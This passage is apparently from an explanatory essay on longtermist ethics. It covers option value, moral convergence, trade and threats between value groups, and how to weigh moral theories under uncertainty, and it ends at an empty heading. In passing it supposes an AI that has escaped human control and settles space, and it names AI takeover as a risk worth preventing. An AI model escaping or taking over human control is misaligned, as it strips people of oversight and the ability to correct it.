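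A commenter on a summary of *The Saturation View* objected that ever more complicated computations could create endlessly many distinct experiences, whose values would add up. The theory prevents this by setting a finite total value for the whole map and treating slight variations as near-duplicates. But MacAskill accepts justifying such features by the attractive conclusions they lead to. The theory is therefore a reason to take bounded and fussy views more seriously, but only weak evidence that value works this way. People who see nothing wrong with endless copies of the best life have little reason to accept the theory.

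### Dividing resources among groups

MacAskill and Assadi have two general arguments against Dichotomy. One is that uncertainty between theories tends to fill in the gap between the two ranges, although this depends on how we compare the theories' scales. The other is that different groups may control different parts of the universe. Suppose that some groups use a share *s* of all resources to make valorium, while everyone else uses theirs a thousandth as well. The future is then worth

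$$s + \frac{1-s}{1000}.$$

If the share *s* is 30%, the future is worth about 0.30. Since *s* could be any other share, the future could have almost any value between 0.001 and 1, even though the best use of resources is a thousand times better than the rest. The same is true if individuals split their wealth between valorium and themselves. Raising *s* from 30% to 31% just before groups settled other star systems would add about 0.01 to the future's value without preventing any existential catastrophe.

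Dividing the universe among groups matters less if value has a low upper limit, since a small share might be enough to come close to that limit. But this holds only if the other groups do little harm. If some of them create a lot of suffering, the future could still be anything from good to terrible.

If variety matters, division could even make the future better. Groups that each pursued the best possible life might all settle on the same one, filling the universe with near-copies of it. In his follow-up, MacAskill suggests that these groups might all prefer an agreement to live in very different ways. Variety would then be a "moral public good", something that everyone values but nobody would produce enough of alone.

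However, dividing the universe among a very large number of groups might restore Dichotomy. Suppose the groups have equal resources and each has an independent 10% chance of making valorium. With ten groups, the share of the universe devoted to valorium could easily be anything from nothing to 30%. With a million groups, it would almost certainly be very close to 10%. The average surviving future would then have about 99% of the value of a best feasible one, because even a one-in-10,000 lucky outcome would hardly raise the share. Nearly all surviving futures would be about equally good, so the main task would be to make sure that humanity survived until the division.

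This is a good reply to the argument from division alone, but it relies on the groups choosing independently. Groups that share a culture, a constitution or the same AI advisers might all make the same mistake. If a few groups held most of the territory, their choices would matter far more than everyone else's. Even if a million equal groups chose independently, people might influence them all before they separated. Raising each group's chance of making valorium from 10% to 11% would make the average surviving future about 10% better. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, that would do as much good as raising its chance of survival to 88%.

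## Whether later generations would use their options well

Postponing the permanent decisions helps only if the people who eventually make them choose better than we would, whether humanity settles other star systems as one group or as a million. Those decision-makers must learn which ends are good, care enough to pursue them, and be able to do so. Each condition can fail separately. Many people today know that factory farms cause misery and still buy the meat, and people who refuse to buy it can't close the farms.

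### Learning, caring and being able to act

Take the simple model in which deciding now picks the best end with probability *p* = 0.3, while waiting raises this to *q* = 0.6 but adds a risk of catastrophe *h* = 0.1. It assumes that later people act on whatever they learn. Suppose instead that they do so with probability *u*, and otherwise choose no better than we would. If every other end is worthless and waiting has no near-term cost, waiting is worth

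$$(1-h)[p+u(q-p)]V.$$

Deciding now is worth *pV*, so waiting is better when

$$u > \frac{hp}{(1-h)(q-p)} = \frac{0.03}{0.27} \approx 0.11.$$

The threshold of one in nine is harder to meet than it looks, because *u* is the chance that later people both care and are able to act. If they had an independent one-in-three chance of each, *u* would only equal the threshold. The threshold is also much higher when a wrong choice loses less. If other ends are worth half as much as the best one, *u* must exceed 0.48.

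People who ignore what they learn might also choose worse than we would. If they had only a 10% chance of picking the best end, *u* would have to exceed 0.47, even if all other ends were worthless. If they had no chance, *u* would have to exceed 0.56.

Advanced AI may help with some of these conditions more than others. In *How long is the long reflection?* (2026), an essay in Forethought's newsletter, Stefan Torges holds that AI can speed up learning but "cannot speed up becoming".

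### The futures that most need correcting

Bostrom's case for preserving humanity's ability to recognise value and act on it depends on all three conditions. Rozendal's master's thesis, *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long-Term Future* (2019), examines whether preventing extinction is valuable at all. In one section, published separately as *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, Rozendal points out that survival is necessary for a wise and powerful humanity but does not guarantee one.

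Rozendal sorts later generations by whether they could change humanity's course and whether they would want to if the future looked bad. Only people who are both able and willing can use the option to stop. But people wise, powerful and coordinated enough to do so would probably have made the future good already. The option is missing in the futures we should fear most, where powerful people are unwise or cannot coordinate. Rozendal allows for rare exceptions, such as a small group of altruists who could safely end a terrible civilisation, though a small group with that power could also end a wonderful one.

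Brauner and Grosse-Holz reach a similar view in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* by asking what it would take for later people to decide against settling space. Later people would need good values and an accurate idea of what settlement would be like, and they would have to resist strong economic incentives and stop every group from leaving. Falling slightly short on one of these could lose the whole benefit, so moderate progress may create no option value.

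Their made-up example shows how little the option might add. In the example, we are equally unsure whether careful reflection would lead us to prioritise preventing suffering, and whether good or indifferent people will control the future. The table gives the value of settling space in each case.

| What reflection would favour | Indifferent people in control | Good people in control |
|---|---|---|
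| Priority to preventing suffering | −100 | −10, or 0 if they can decide not to settle |
| A balance of happiness and suffering | −5 | 100 |

Without the option, the average is −3.75. With it, the average rises to −1.25 because good people avoid the loss of 10. The loss of 100 remains because indifferent people would not use the option. If they used it whenever settlement was harmful, the average would be 25.

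The proportion of bad futures that people would stop can therefore be misleading. For the pessimist who saw a 40% chance of a future worth 1 and a 60% chance of one worth −1, stopping just over a third of the bad futures was enough to justify survival. But suppose nine in ten of the bad futures are worth −0.2 and the rest are worth −8.2, so that their average is still −1. People who stopped all the mild ones and none of the terrible ones would stop 90% of bad futures, but survival would have an expected value of about −0.09.

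This criticism matters most to people who give priority to preventing suffering. In the table, someone sure of the balanced view expects settlement to be worth 47.5 with or without the option, so they have a reason to want humanity to survive either way. Someone sure that preventing suffering comes first expects −55 without the option and −50 with it. Their case for survival would have to depend almost entirely on the option, but the option removes only a small part of the expected harm.

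*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* collects several versions of this criticism. Lukas Gloor objects to preventing extinction now and leaving moral philosophy to our descendants. He argues that if they concluded that suffering matters most, they would act on that conclusion only in futures already run by careful altruists, where it is least needed. Anthony DiGiovanni adds that settlements separated by astronomical distances may be unable to coordinate, even if their people agree. A reader was pessimistic even about careful reflection, because people might still decide to punish wrongdoers severely or to accept enormous suffering for the sake of enormous happiness.

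Option value still has some worth. Gloor accepts that it makes preventing extinction considerably more important, especially for someone who gives substantial weight to views on which happy lives add value. Later generations might also discover new considerations that change how we should think about suffering. Another reader pointed out that the criticism is about preventing extinction, so it does not refute the case for other ways of keeping options open. For example, a temporary ban on claims to star systems could help prevent the careless expansion that DiGiovanni fears.

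### Other reasons to want humanity to survive

Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that reducing extinction risk is good in expectation on many moral views, although they think its option value is modest. Their main reason is that later people are unlikely to want the exact opposite of what we would want after reflection. If later people's values differ from ours, they will probably care about things that seem neutral to us. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips, for instance, would not be opposed to happy lives as such. So people and machines will probably use far more resources to create things we value than to deliberately create suffering.

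Suffering can still be a side effect, as factory farming shows. Future people might create huge numbers of digital minds as tools and not care how those minds feel. Brauner and Grosse-Holz reply that a little concern for such minds could prevent most of their suffering with little effort. They are less confident about a future that resembles today's world. In their model of that future, settling space is good if we weight animals by their number of neurons, but bad if we weight them by the square root of that number, which gives small wild animals more weight.

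One rough estimate assumes that future people will devote 40 times as many resources to aims we would share as to directly opposed ones. Happiness created on purpose would then outweigh suffering created on purpose, unless a unit of resources spent on suffering did more than 40 times as much harm as a unit spent on happiness did good. Many people who prioritise preventing suffering would accept a ratio that high.

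If humanity went extinct, another species that evolved on Earth, aliens, or an AI that had escaped human control might still settle space. Suppose a pessimist values human settlement at −10 and thinks that, if we died out, there would be a 50% chance of settlement by others worth −16. Extinction would then be worth −8, only slightly better than human survival. If the others' settlement were worth less than −20, the pessimist should want humanity to survive. More speculatively, our descendants might find suffering elsewhere in the universe that they could relieve.

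Brauner and Grosse-Holz also argue that, as a side effect, measures against extinction from pandemics or nuclear war can prevent smaller disasters that would kill hundreds of millions of people and leave the survivors with worse values and institutions. They estimate that this long-run benefit is about half as large as the benefit of preventing extinction itself. Efforts to reduce risk may also promote peace and cooperation. These are good reasons for a pessimist to support arms control, but much weaker reasons to support a bunker that would only keep a few people alive.

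Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect most targeted work against extinction to look roughly neutral to someone who gives strong priority to suffering, doubts that reflection will change this, and holds unusual values. The exception is preventing an AI takeover, because the AI would probably settle space too. The case for survival therefore rests on more than option value, but it is weak for many of the people whom the option-value argument was meant to reassure.

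### Would people agree on what is good?

Even if very few possible futures are near-best, people might reach one by aiming for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Moorhouse and MacAskill, examines how likely this is. For people to reach such a future through agreement alone, most of those with power would have to form an accurate view of what is good and be motivated to act on it.

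People agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but these are useful for almost any aim, so the agreement may not last once technology lets people pursue their final aims directly. A life designed for the most intense pleasure could be very different from one designed to satisfy as many desires as possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to two people walking from the same place in slightly different directions, who are still close after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles.

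Past moral progress is also weak evidence of future agreement. The spread of liberal values may have depended on which countries industrialised first or won wars, or on what made an industrial economy productive. Much of the progress came from oppressed people protesting and organising on their own behalf, which neither chickens nor digital minds designed never to complain could do.

AI could correct the factual mistakes and errors in reasoning that cause many moral disagreements. But people may ask their AI advisers only how to pursue the values they already have, much as politicians choose advisers who share their outlook. Even if an adviser correctly predicted that someone would change their mind after a million years of thought, that person might not want to act on the prediction now.

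How much agreement to expect depends partly on whether there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks or wants, as moral realism claims. If there are, careful people everywhere might discover the same facts. But Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the correct view to seem strange to most people, who may not want to act on it. Some philosophers think that sincerely believing an act is wrong always gives a person some motivation to avoid it. If so, people might avoid learning moral facts that would make them give up something they enjoy. Others think a person can hold such a belief without being motivated by it.

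MacAskill has been surprised by how many people think that even a global dictator would have quite a good chance of working out what is good and then producing a near-best future. The dictator would have the power to do this, and AI advisers might supply the knowledge. But a dictator could learn exactly what is good and still prefer being glorified and obeyed, and nobody would be able to object.

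If moral realism is false, people who know what is best may be more likely to care about it. On one such view, the best outcome for you to pursue is whatever you would want after reflecting in the way you think best. You are then more likely to care about the answer, but other people have less reason to reach the same one. Two people who agree that only pleasure matters must still decide which pleasures are best and which physical systems produce them most efficiently. Moorhouse and MacAskill think shared human preferences are far too vague to settle such questions in the same way for everyone.

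This argument is strongest if a near-best future is a narrow target. On an easygoing view, people could disagree about the best kind of pleasure and still create a future that was nearly as good as possible by everyone's standards. If moral realism is false, it is unclear whose standards should decide whether later generations chose "well". For someone who wants their own considered values to prevail, leaving the choice to people with different values may have little option value, however wise those people are.

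### Pooling what people know

People who want to do whatever is right, even if it differs from what they now believe, have a reason to treat one another's moral views as evidence. Suppose 101 such people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no moral question correctly, and their errors are independent. A majority vote would then be right about 98% of the time. This is an example of Condorcet's jury theorem.

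The result depends on people's judgements being independent, better than chance and about the same question. If they all followed the same AI adviser, the majority would be right only 60% of the time. If each had a 40% chance of being right, the majority would be right only about 2% of the time. Pooling works well if everyone is estimating the same moral fact, but much less well if each person is working out what they themselves would want after reflection.

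*Convergence and Compromise* notes that combining people's best guesses about what is right can produce very different results from giving people what they want. Voters could therefore know enough to choose well but live under institutions that count only their interests or reward them for voting with their social group.

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (April 2026) considers how the number of people with power affects their thinking. A lone ruler may hear only from sycophants, so the essay argues that their thinking would improve greatly if there were tens or hundreds of powerful people who disagreed and could argue as equals. Someone with rare values may also notice a kind of good that everyone else has missed, and have the resources to develop the case for it. The essay estimates that this benefit continues up to about 10,000 people with power. These figures are guesses, but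 they support the modest conclusion that people who want to do what is right should worry if nobody with power disagrees with them.

### What very rich people would want next

Later generations may be millions or billions of times richer than we are. Most people benefit less and less from each extra dollar they spend on themselves, while each extra dollar spent on helping others can do nearly as much good as the one before. It therefore seems that even slightly altruistic people would eventually spend most of their wealth on moral aims.

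The argument suggests that surplus wealth will go to wants that are hard to satisfy, but these need not be moral. Someone might want 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000, collect galaxies, or try to own a greater number of enormous artworks than a rival. Others may spend their surplus on a religion or ideology that is mistaken about what is good.

The way today's billionaires use their wealth gives little support to the hopeful view. Moorhouse and MacAskill put billionaires' total wealth at about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that income. New technology will probably also give people more ways to spend money on themselves.

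### Trade between groups with different values

If only some people come to hold the right values, they may be able to trade with everyone else. Suppose most people would be satisfied with a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, while a few want as much happiness as possible across the universe. The majority could keep the Milky Way and let the minority have the other galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Groups may also benefit from trade because they differ in patience or tolerance for risk. Advanced AI could make such deals easy to negotiate and enforce.

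Trade is much harder if every group always wants more resources. Two groups might create something both value, such as minds that are very happy and very wise. But if each group starts with half the resources, even a perfect combination can only double what each gets. A hundredfold gain for everyone would require 100 groups to find a single use of resources that was nearly ideal for all of them. Groups with similar values may gain especially little from trade. Two groups that each want to fill the universe with worship of their own god may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

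*The value of moral diversity* uses a simple model to show why the number of people with power might matter. In the model, most people care only about nearby galaxies. A few are devoted to the correct values, and a few are rivals who want the distant galaxies for something else. These two groups divide the distant galaxies equally per person. If each group makes up one person in 10,000, then 100 people with power would achieve about 1% of the possible value on average, 1,000 about 9% and 10,000 about 43%. The average cannot exceed 50%, because the rivals get as much on average as the devoted people do.

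Adding people also raises the risk of including someone willing and able to destroy everything. Accounting for this, Forethought finds that adding people stops helping at about 10,000. Forethought assumes that people with power differ from one another as much as randomly chosen humans do. Members of a group that seized power together would probably be much more alike, so a coup by 1,000 people could be far worse than the model implies.

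### How threats could undo the gains

The ability to make binding deals could also make threats more effective. In an example from *Convergence and Compromise*, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. Alice could threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources. Bob would then have to give up resources he could use for what he values or risk the animals suffering. People with good values might be especially vulnerable, since they care about many possible victims and may be unwilling to make threats of their own.

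Carrying out even a few threats could destroy much of the future's value, especially on theories where one terrible star system can spoil a universe of happy ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if threats use up a small but meaningful share of resources, a mostly-great future is likely only on a fairly narrow group of theories. On these theories, goodness has an upper limit, happiness can directly offset suffering, and suffering does not weigh much more than happiness. Without such threats, Moorhouse and MacAskill expect trade to work well on most theories with an upper limit, though not on linear ones.

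Brauner and Grosse-Holz are more optimistic. They expect such threats to use few resources, because the threats leave everyone worse off. But a threat can be worth making if the victim will probably give in, and its maker may sometimes have to carry it out to remain credible. There is little public research on how to prevent this, partly because publishing it might prompt people to make such threats. The size of the problem is therefore very uncertain. The risk is another reason for people who prioritise reducing suffering to doubt that survival will turn out well.

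MacAskill still considers partial agreement followed by trade the most likely route to a near-best future. In *What We Owe the Future*, he put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, below 1% of what it could be. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, he raises the estimate to 5–10%, largely because of such arguments. He calls the arguments for trade a good reason for optimism, but in doing so he partly sets aside risks of vast suffering.

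### Paying for what everyone values a little

People might do better by looking for something they all value slightly. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) describes a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with copies of themselves or with something everyone values, such as happy civilisations. Each person values a galaxy of their own copies 1,000 times as much as a galaxy of the shared good, and does not care about other people's copies. Acting alone, they would all choose copies. But if they all agreed to switch, each would give up one galaxy of copies and get a million galaxies of the shared good, which they would value 1,000 times as much.

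Such civilisations would be a moral public good, as variety might be. In a more detailed example, a person's satisfaction is

$$\sqrt{x}+0.025y+(5\times10^{-12})g,$$

where *x* is their spending on ordinary personal needs, *y* their spending on copies of themselves, and *g* everyone's total spending on the shared good. The world has $100 trillion to spend.

| Who controls the money | Personal needs | Copies | Shared good |
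|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

When everyone acts together, each dollar that a person gives up adds $10 billion to the shared good. That is worth 0.05 to them, twice as much as a dollar spent on copies. So almost all the money goes to the shared good, even though everyone values a dollar spent on their own copies five billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good. If people can coordinate, they may not have to become much more altruistic to use their options well.

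But the result depends on people's preferences. Many people today seem to give a fixed share of their money to good causes, and rarely give much more when they learn that a charity is extremely effective. If future people behave the same way, coordination will not change how much they spend on the shared good. If people's personal wants are easy to satisfy, a single ruler may spend more on the shared good than billions of people who cannot coordinate, because satisfying one person's wants takes fewer resources.

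Coordinating to fund a shared good is difficult because everyone would prefer the others to pay. One person can block a contract that needs everyone's signature, but if only 90% must sign, each person is tempted to be among the other 10%. Advanced technology might even let people avoid being asked to contribute by changing their values so that they no longer want the good. Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely but keeping governments that can tax people to pay for goods they vote for.

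The shared good might also be the wrong one. People could agree to punish wrongdoers excessively, or to fill space with happy human-like minds when other minds would flourish far more. If nationalists value their country's glory 100 times as much as the good of everyone, a billion of them would rather cooperate with one another than with all ten billion people. A government strong enough to tax distant galaxies could let a majority ban whatever a minority considers most valuable, even if the minority is right.

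## Comparing moral theories that disagree about the stakes

A majority that bans a minority's way of using distant galaxies cannot be sure that the minority is wrong. One person can have the same doubt if they find several moral theories plausible and each recommends a different future. Treating this doubt like doubt about facts, by choosing the option with the highest expected value, seems natural but requires a common scale. Someone deciding whether to carry a raincoat has one, because they can compare the nuisance of carrying it with the nuisance of getting wet. Each moral theory has its own scale, however, and nothing in the theories themselves settles how many units of one are worth a unit of another.

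In *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, Greaves and Ord (2017) illustrate the problem with two populations, one of four people with a wellbeing of 50 each and one of 16 people with a wellbeing of 25 each. The average view ranks populations by average wellbeing, so it puts the smaller one ahead by 25. The total view puts the larger one ahead by 200. Someone who thinks the two views equally likely might conclude that the larger population's expected value is higher by 87.5. But multiplying all the average view's numbers by a million wouldn't change how it ranks populations or gambles. The smaller population would then be ahead by 25 million on that view, and its expected value across both views would be much higher. So we can't say that more is at stake on one theory than on another until we have chosen a common measure.

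There are three main ways to compare the stakes across moral theories. We can look for something that two theories agree about. For example, the total view and a view on which only people alive today matter could agree on the value of improving a living person's life, and disagree only about who else counts. We can ignore the content of the theories and equalise some statistical feature across them, such as the gap in value between the best and worst outcomes. Or we can suppose that each theory comes with an absolute amount of value, so that two theories could rank everything identically and still differ in how much it all matters. Some philosophers think all such comparisons are meaningless.

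### When the total view takes over

If there is a common measure of value across theories, the expected-value approach multiplies an option's value on each theory by our credence in that theory, meaning how likely we think it is to be true, and adds up the results. The ranking of options therefore depends on how much they differ in value on each theory, as well as on our credence in it. For example, someone who is 99.9% sure that all options are equally good, and who divides the remaining 0.1% equally between two other theories, should act exactly as if they were 50% confident in each of those two, because the first theory adds the same amount to every option.

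Greaves and Ord show that, when populations are large enough, this approach tends to rank options as the total view does, even if we have low credence in that view. For example, adding one person with a good but below-average life to a huge population is a loss on the average view. That loss shrinks towards zero as the population grows, because one person hardly changes an average of billions, while the gain on the total view stays the same. The total view also tends to dominate in decisions about preventing extinction, but for a different reason. If only people alive today matter, the strongest objection to a safety measure is the burden it places on them. That burden doesn't grow with the number of future people, whereas the measure's value on the total view does.

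In their example, humanity would otherwise last another million years, with seven billion new people each century. The present generation can give up 0.1% of its lifetime wellbeing to cut the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. On the total view, the expected gain is a tenth of one generation's wellbeing and the cost is a thousandth, so the net gain is 99 times the cost. The sacrifice is therefore worthwhile if our credence in the total view is more than about 1% of our credence in the view that only present people matter.

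In a second example, the present generation lowers its quality of life by 10% for a century to settle 100,000 planets. Each settlement lasts 200,000 years, with a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life. The net gain on the total view is 100 million times the loss to present people, so a credence of about one in 100 million in that view is enough.

Greaves and Ord deny that an absurd theory is determining the choice in these cases. Every theory of population ethics has some implausible implications, so they think an honest inquirer should probably have a credence of at least 1% in the total view. Someone with exactly 1% credence in the total view and 99% in the view that only present people matter would be at the break-even point in the extinction example. The settlement example is far more lopsided, and its conclusion would hold under much less favourable assumptions.

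Both calculations assume that the theories agree on the value of helping people alive today. If we equalise a statistical feature instead, Greaves and Ord say that "all bets are off". The dominant theory may also be a critical-level view, which counts only wellbeing above a threshold. Someone with 40% credence in the total view and 10% in a theory with a threshold of α should act as if they had 50% credence in a threshold of α/5. If most future lives would fall below this combined threshold, the same arithmetic would count heavily against a long future.

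The result therefore gives some support to ensuring humanity's survival, but little to keeping its choices open. The reasoning for preventing extinction also supports filling the galaxy with people, which an environmentalist might see as the greatest irreversible mistake.

### A safe option and a hopeful one

An example in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* shows how much can depend on the common measure. It uses three versions of utilitarianism, each with a credence of one third. In the first, value has no limits. In the second, it has an upper and a lower limit, and in the third, only an upper limit.

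A safe option has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a best feasible future and a 5% chance of extinction. An upside option has a 70% chance of a best feasible future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst feasible future. The last two columns of the table below show each option's expected value.

| Theory | Best future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Worst future | Safe option | Upside option |
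|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | 1 | 0.0001 | 0 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Bounded both ways | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −1 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Bounded above | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −10,000 | 0.77 | −999.3 |
| Average | | | | | 0.53 | −333 |

The averages strongly favour the safe option, but they assume that the gap between extinction and the best future, which each theory's scale sets at 1, is equally large on all three theories. Suppose we multiply the unbounded theory's values by 10,000, so that its worst future is as bad as the worst future on the theory with only an upper limit. The safe option then averages about 167 and the upside option about 1,667, although each theory still ranks the options in every choice as before. Any multiplier above about 1,800 gives the upside option the higher average.

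Almost all of the upside option's low score on the first scale comes from its 10% chance of the worst future. If that 10% were a chance of extinction instead, the upside option would average 0.70 and beat the safe one. But a one-in-10,000 chance of the worst future would put the safe option ahead again. On the second scale, the upside option would win even if the whole 30% chance of failure were a chance of the worst future. The choice of scale therefore determines whether the danger of immense suffering on one theory outweighs the loss of an immensely good future on another.

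*Beyond Existential Risk* argues against Dichotomy that moral uncertainty fills in the gap between near-worthless and very good futures. Whether it does also depends on the choice of scale. On the first scale, common-sense utopia has an average value of 0.53, about midway between extinction and the best future, so it fills the gap. On the second scale, it averages 0.87 while the best future averages 3,334. Common-sense utopia is then worth less than a thousandth of the best future, so the gap remains.

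### Choosing a common scale

Forethought considers several other measures. The table applies four of them to the same two options, with extinction fixed at 0. Each row has its own units, so figures can be compared only within a row.

| What the theories agree on | Safe option | Upside option |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between extinction and the best future | 0.53 | −333 |
| Gap between the worst future and extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 |
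| Gap between the worst and best futures | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Separate comparisons between pairs of theories | 167 | 1,667 |

Forethought rejects the first three rules because they all depend on how large the universe is. Starting around the 1920s, astronomers learned that the universe we can affect is more than a billion times larger than people had thought. On an unbounded theory, the best feasible future is therefore over a billion times better than it had seemed. If the gap in value between extinction and that future must always count as 1, a choice with fixed stakes, such as whether to save one city, would now count for less than a billionth as much on that theory as it did before. It seems absurd that discovering more galaxies should make an unbounded theory almost irrelevant to decisions that have nothing to do with them.

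Variance normalisation is a more promising statistical rule. It rescales each theory's values so that all theories have the same variance, a measure of how widely values are spread around their average. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, defend it as the best way to give each theory an equal say. They would apply it once, across all the decisions a person might face, with each decision weighted by how likely it was before the person had any evidence. Applying it separately to each decision can produce cyclic recommendations, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A.

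Under Forethought's assumptions, variance normalisation makes the two options almost equally good, with the safe one slightly ahead. A different starting distribution can easily change this. If the best and worst futures each have a starting probability of 1%, and common-sense utopia and extinction share the rest equally, the upside option wins. If the starting probability of the worst future is cut to 0.01%, the safe option wins, because rarer disasters add less to the spread of values, so each one counts for more after rescaling. Two people could therefore accept the same rule, three theories and credences, and still disagree because they started with different guesses about how common terrible futures are.

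The table's last row compares the theories using points on which they seem to agree, rather than statistics. Two of the theories set no limit on how bad suffering can be. Forethought suggests that these two agree about the badness of suffering, since they give the same answer in every choice that involves only bad things. Putting them on the same scale requires multiplying the unbounded theory's values by 10,000. The two theories with an upper limit then seem to agree about the gap between zero and that limit, because any reason for setting the limit at a particular level applies to both. Together, these two comparisons put all three theories on one scale.

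Each step is a judgement that somebody could reject, but another natural starting point leads to the same ranking. If we assume that all three theories agree about the value of common-sense utopia, a society of known size, we have to multiply the unbounded theory's values by 8,000, and the upside option still ranks first. Forethought concludes only that unbounded theories should probably count for more when all the options are better than extinction. That seems fair for these three theories, but it makes the choice depend heavily on a theory that many people find hard to believe.

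### Ever more extreme theories

If one theory can count for 10,000 times as much as another, it is hard to say what the limit should be. If theories come with absolute amounts of value, there could be a version of utilitarianism that ranks everything in the usual way but on which everything matters a million times more. Greaves and Ord call such theories "hysterical" and think we should give them very low credence, which seems reasonable for any one of them.

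The trouble is that there is no most extreme version. In an invented example, a series of theories has credences of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, while the stakes are 4 on the first theory, 16 on the second, 64 on the third, and four times higher at each further step. The theories take turns in favouring two options. The expected advantage of the first option is then

$$2 - 4 + 8 - 16 + 32 - \dots$$

The running total goes from 2 to −2, then to 6, −10 and 22, and never converges. The expected value therefore does not exist, so the first option is neither better than, worse than, nor equal to the second. If all the theories favoured the same option, the total would grow without limit, and theories with almost no credence would determine the decision.

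The sum converges if credence falls faster than the stakes rise. If credence falls to a tenth at each step, the later theories soon add very little to it. But finding a theory impossible to believe is not itself a reason to think that doubling its stakes should more than halve its probability. Equalising the gap between each theory's best and worst outcomes avoids the problem completely, since no theory can then put two options more than one unit apart. However, it leads to the absurd result about the size of the universe, and it doesn't work for theories that have no best or worst outcome.

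### Deciding without a common scale

Several methods avoid comparing the theories' scales. The simplest, My Favourite Theory, is to follow whichever theory we find most likely. But someone could have 10% credence in egoism and 9% in each of ten versions of utilitarianism. Egoism would then be their favourite theory, and the method could recommend an act that they are 90% sure is wrong.

Another method, My Favourite Option, picks whatever is most likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, compare the methods using the example of Kira, who is ordering dinner. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, 30% that the welfare of vertebrates matters too, 10% that even clams matter, and 20% that eating pork is forbidden. Her favourite theory recommends the pork pie, which she would enjoy most. Linguine with clams is the option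 most likely to be permissible, at 50%. The lentil curry has only a 30% chance of being permissible, but it is the only dish that isn't seriously wrong on any of the four views. Neither of the simple methods can take the seriousness of a wrong into account.

Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to our credence in it. In Newberry and Ord's version, the delegates bargain and then vote, believing that each option will win with a probability equal to its share of the votes. Even a large majority then has a reason to make concessions to a small minority, because the minority might win. In fact the option with the most votes wins, so no lottery can select something almost nobody wanted. Newberry and Ord think Kira's parliament would probably choose the curry.

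A parliament would also look for an alternative to the safe and upside options. If the delegates could not agree, they would expect a two-thirds chance of the safe option and a one-third chance of the upside option. Somebody might then propose a middle option with a 40% chance of the best future, a 45% chance of common-sense utopia, a 15% chance of extinction and no chance of the worst future.

| Theory | Safe | Upside | Lottery between them | Middle |
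|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Bounded both ways | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Bounded above | 0.77 | −999.3 | −332.6 | 0.76 |

All the delegates would prefer the middle option to the lottery, so they could agree on it without knowing how the theories' scales compare. Maximising expected value would also favour the middle option on the first scale, but would favour the upside option on the second.

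Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, turn the idea of negotiation into a formula. They use the Nash bargaining solution, which chooses the option with the highest value of

$$\prod_i (u_i - d_i)^{p_i}.$$

Here *u*<sub>i</sub> is the option's value on theory *i*, *p*<sub>i</sub> is our credence in that theory, and *d*<sub>i</sub> is the value on that theory of the outcome if the talks fail. Multiplying one theory's values by a million multiplies the result by the same factor for every option, so it cannot change the ranking. If each *d*<sub>i</sub> is the value of the outcome that theory *i* ranks lowest, this rule also selects the middle option.

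But if only the original two options are available, the Nash bargaining formula recommends a lottery with a two-thirds chance of the safe option, which still leaves a 3% chance of the worst possible future. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt notice something similar about charity. Many donors who are torn between fighting poverty and helping animals want to divide their money, and Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, find it intuitive to divide it in proportion to one's credences. If the good done increases linearly with the money spent, the Nash formula would recommend such a division. But giving everything to one cause on the toss of a suitably weighted coin would score just as well, and most of these donors probably would not be as happy with that.

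The answer can also depend on how we group our decisions. In another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to prevent extinction or to help homeless people. She is equally confident in utilitarianism and common-sense morality. The donation matters far more under utilitarianism, and the killing matters far more under common-sense morality. If she bargains over both decisions together, she lets the two die and gives the money to prevent extinction, a combination worth 9 on each theory. If she treats them separately, she tosses a coin for each, and her expected result is 0 on both theories.

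Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that My Favourite Theory, My Favourite Option and even variance normalisation can prescribe a series of choices that is worse, on every theory a person finds plausible, than the opposite series. A parliament could avoid this by making all of a person's decisions at once, but nobody could work out what it would decide. If it meets separately for each decision, its choices can cycle, as they can in real parliaments. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one version of maximising expected value, although they accept that it is somewhat better at resisting extreme theories.

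A last possibility is to accept that some values are incomparable, and to call one option better only when it is better on every theory, or on every reasonable common scale. This avoids false precision but leaves most hard choices unsettled. For example, neither the safe nor the upside option is better than the other, and the middle option is not better than either. Moreover, Newberry and Ord note that on one way of calculating expected value, even a tiny credence in a theory on which all options are incomparable makes every option incomparable with every other.

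### Which methods favour keeping options open

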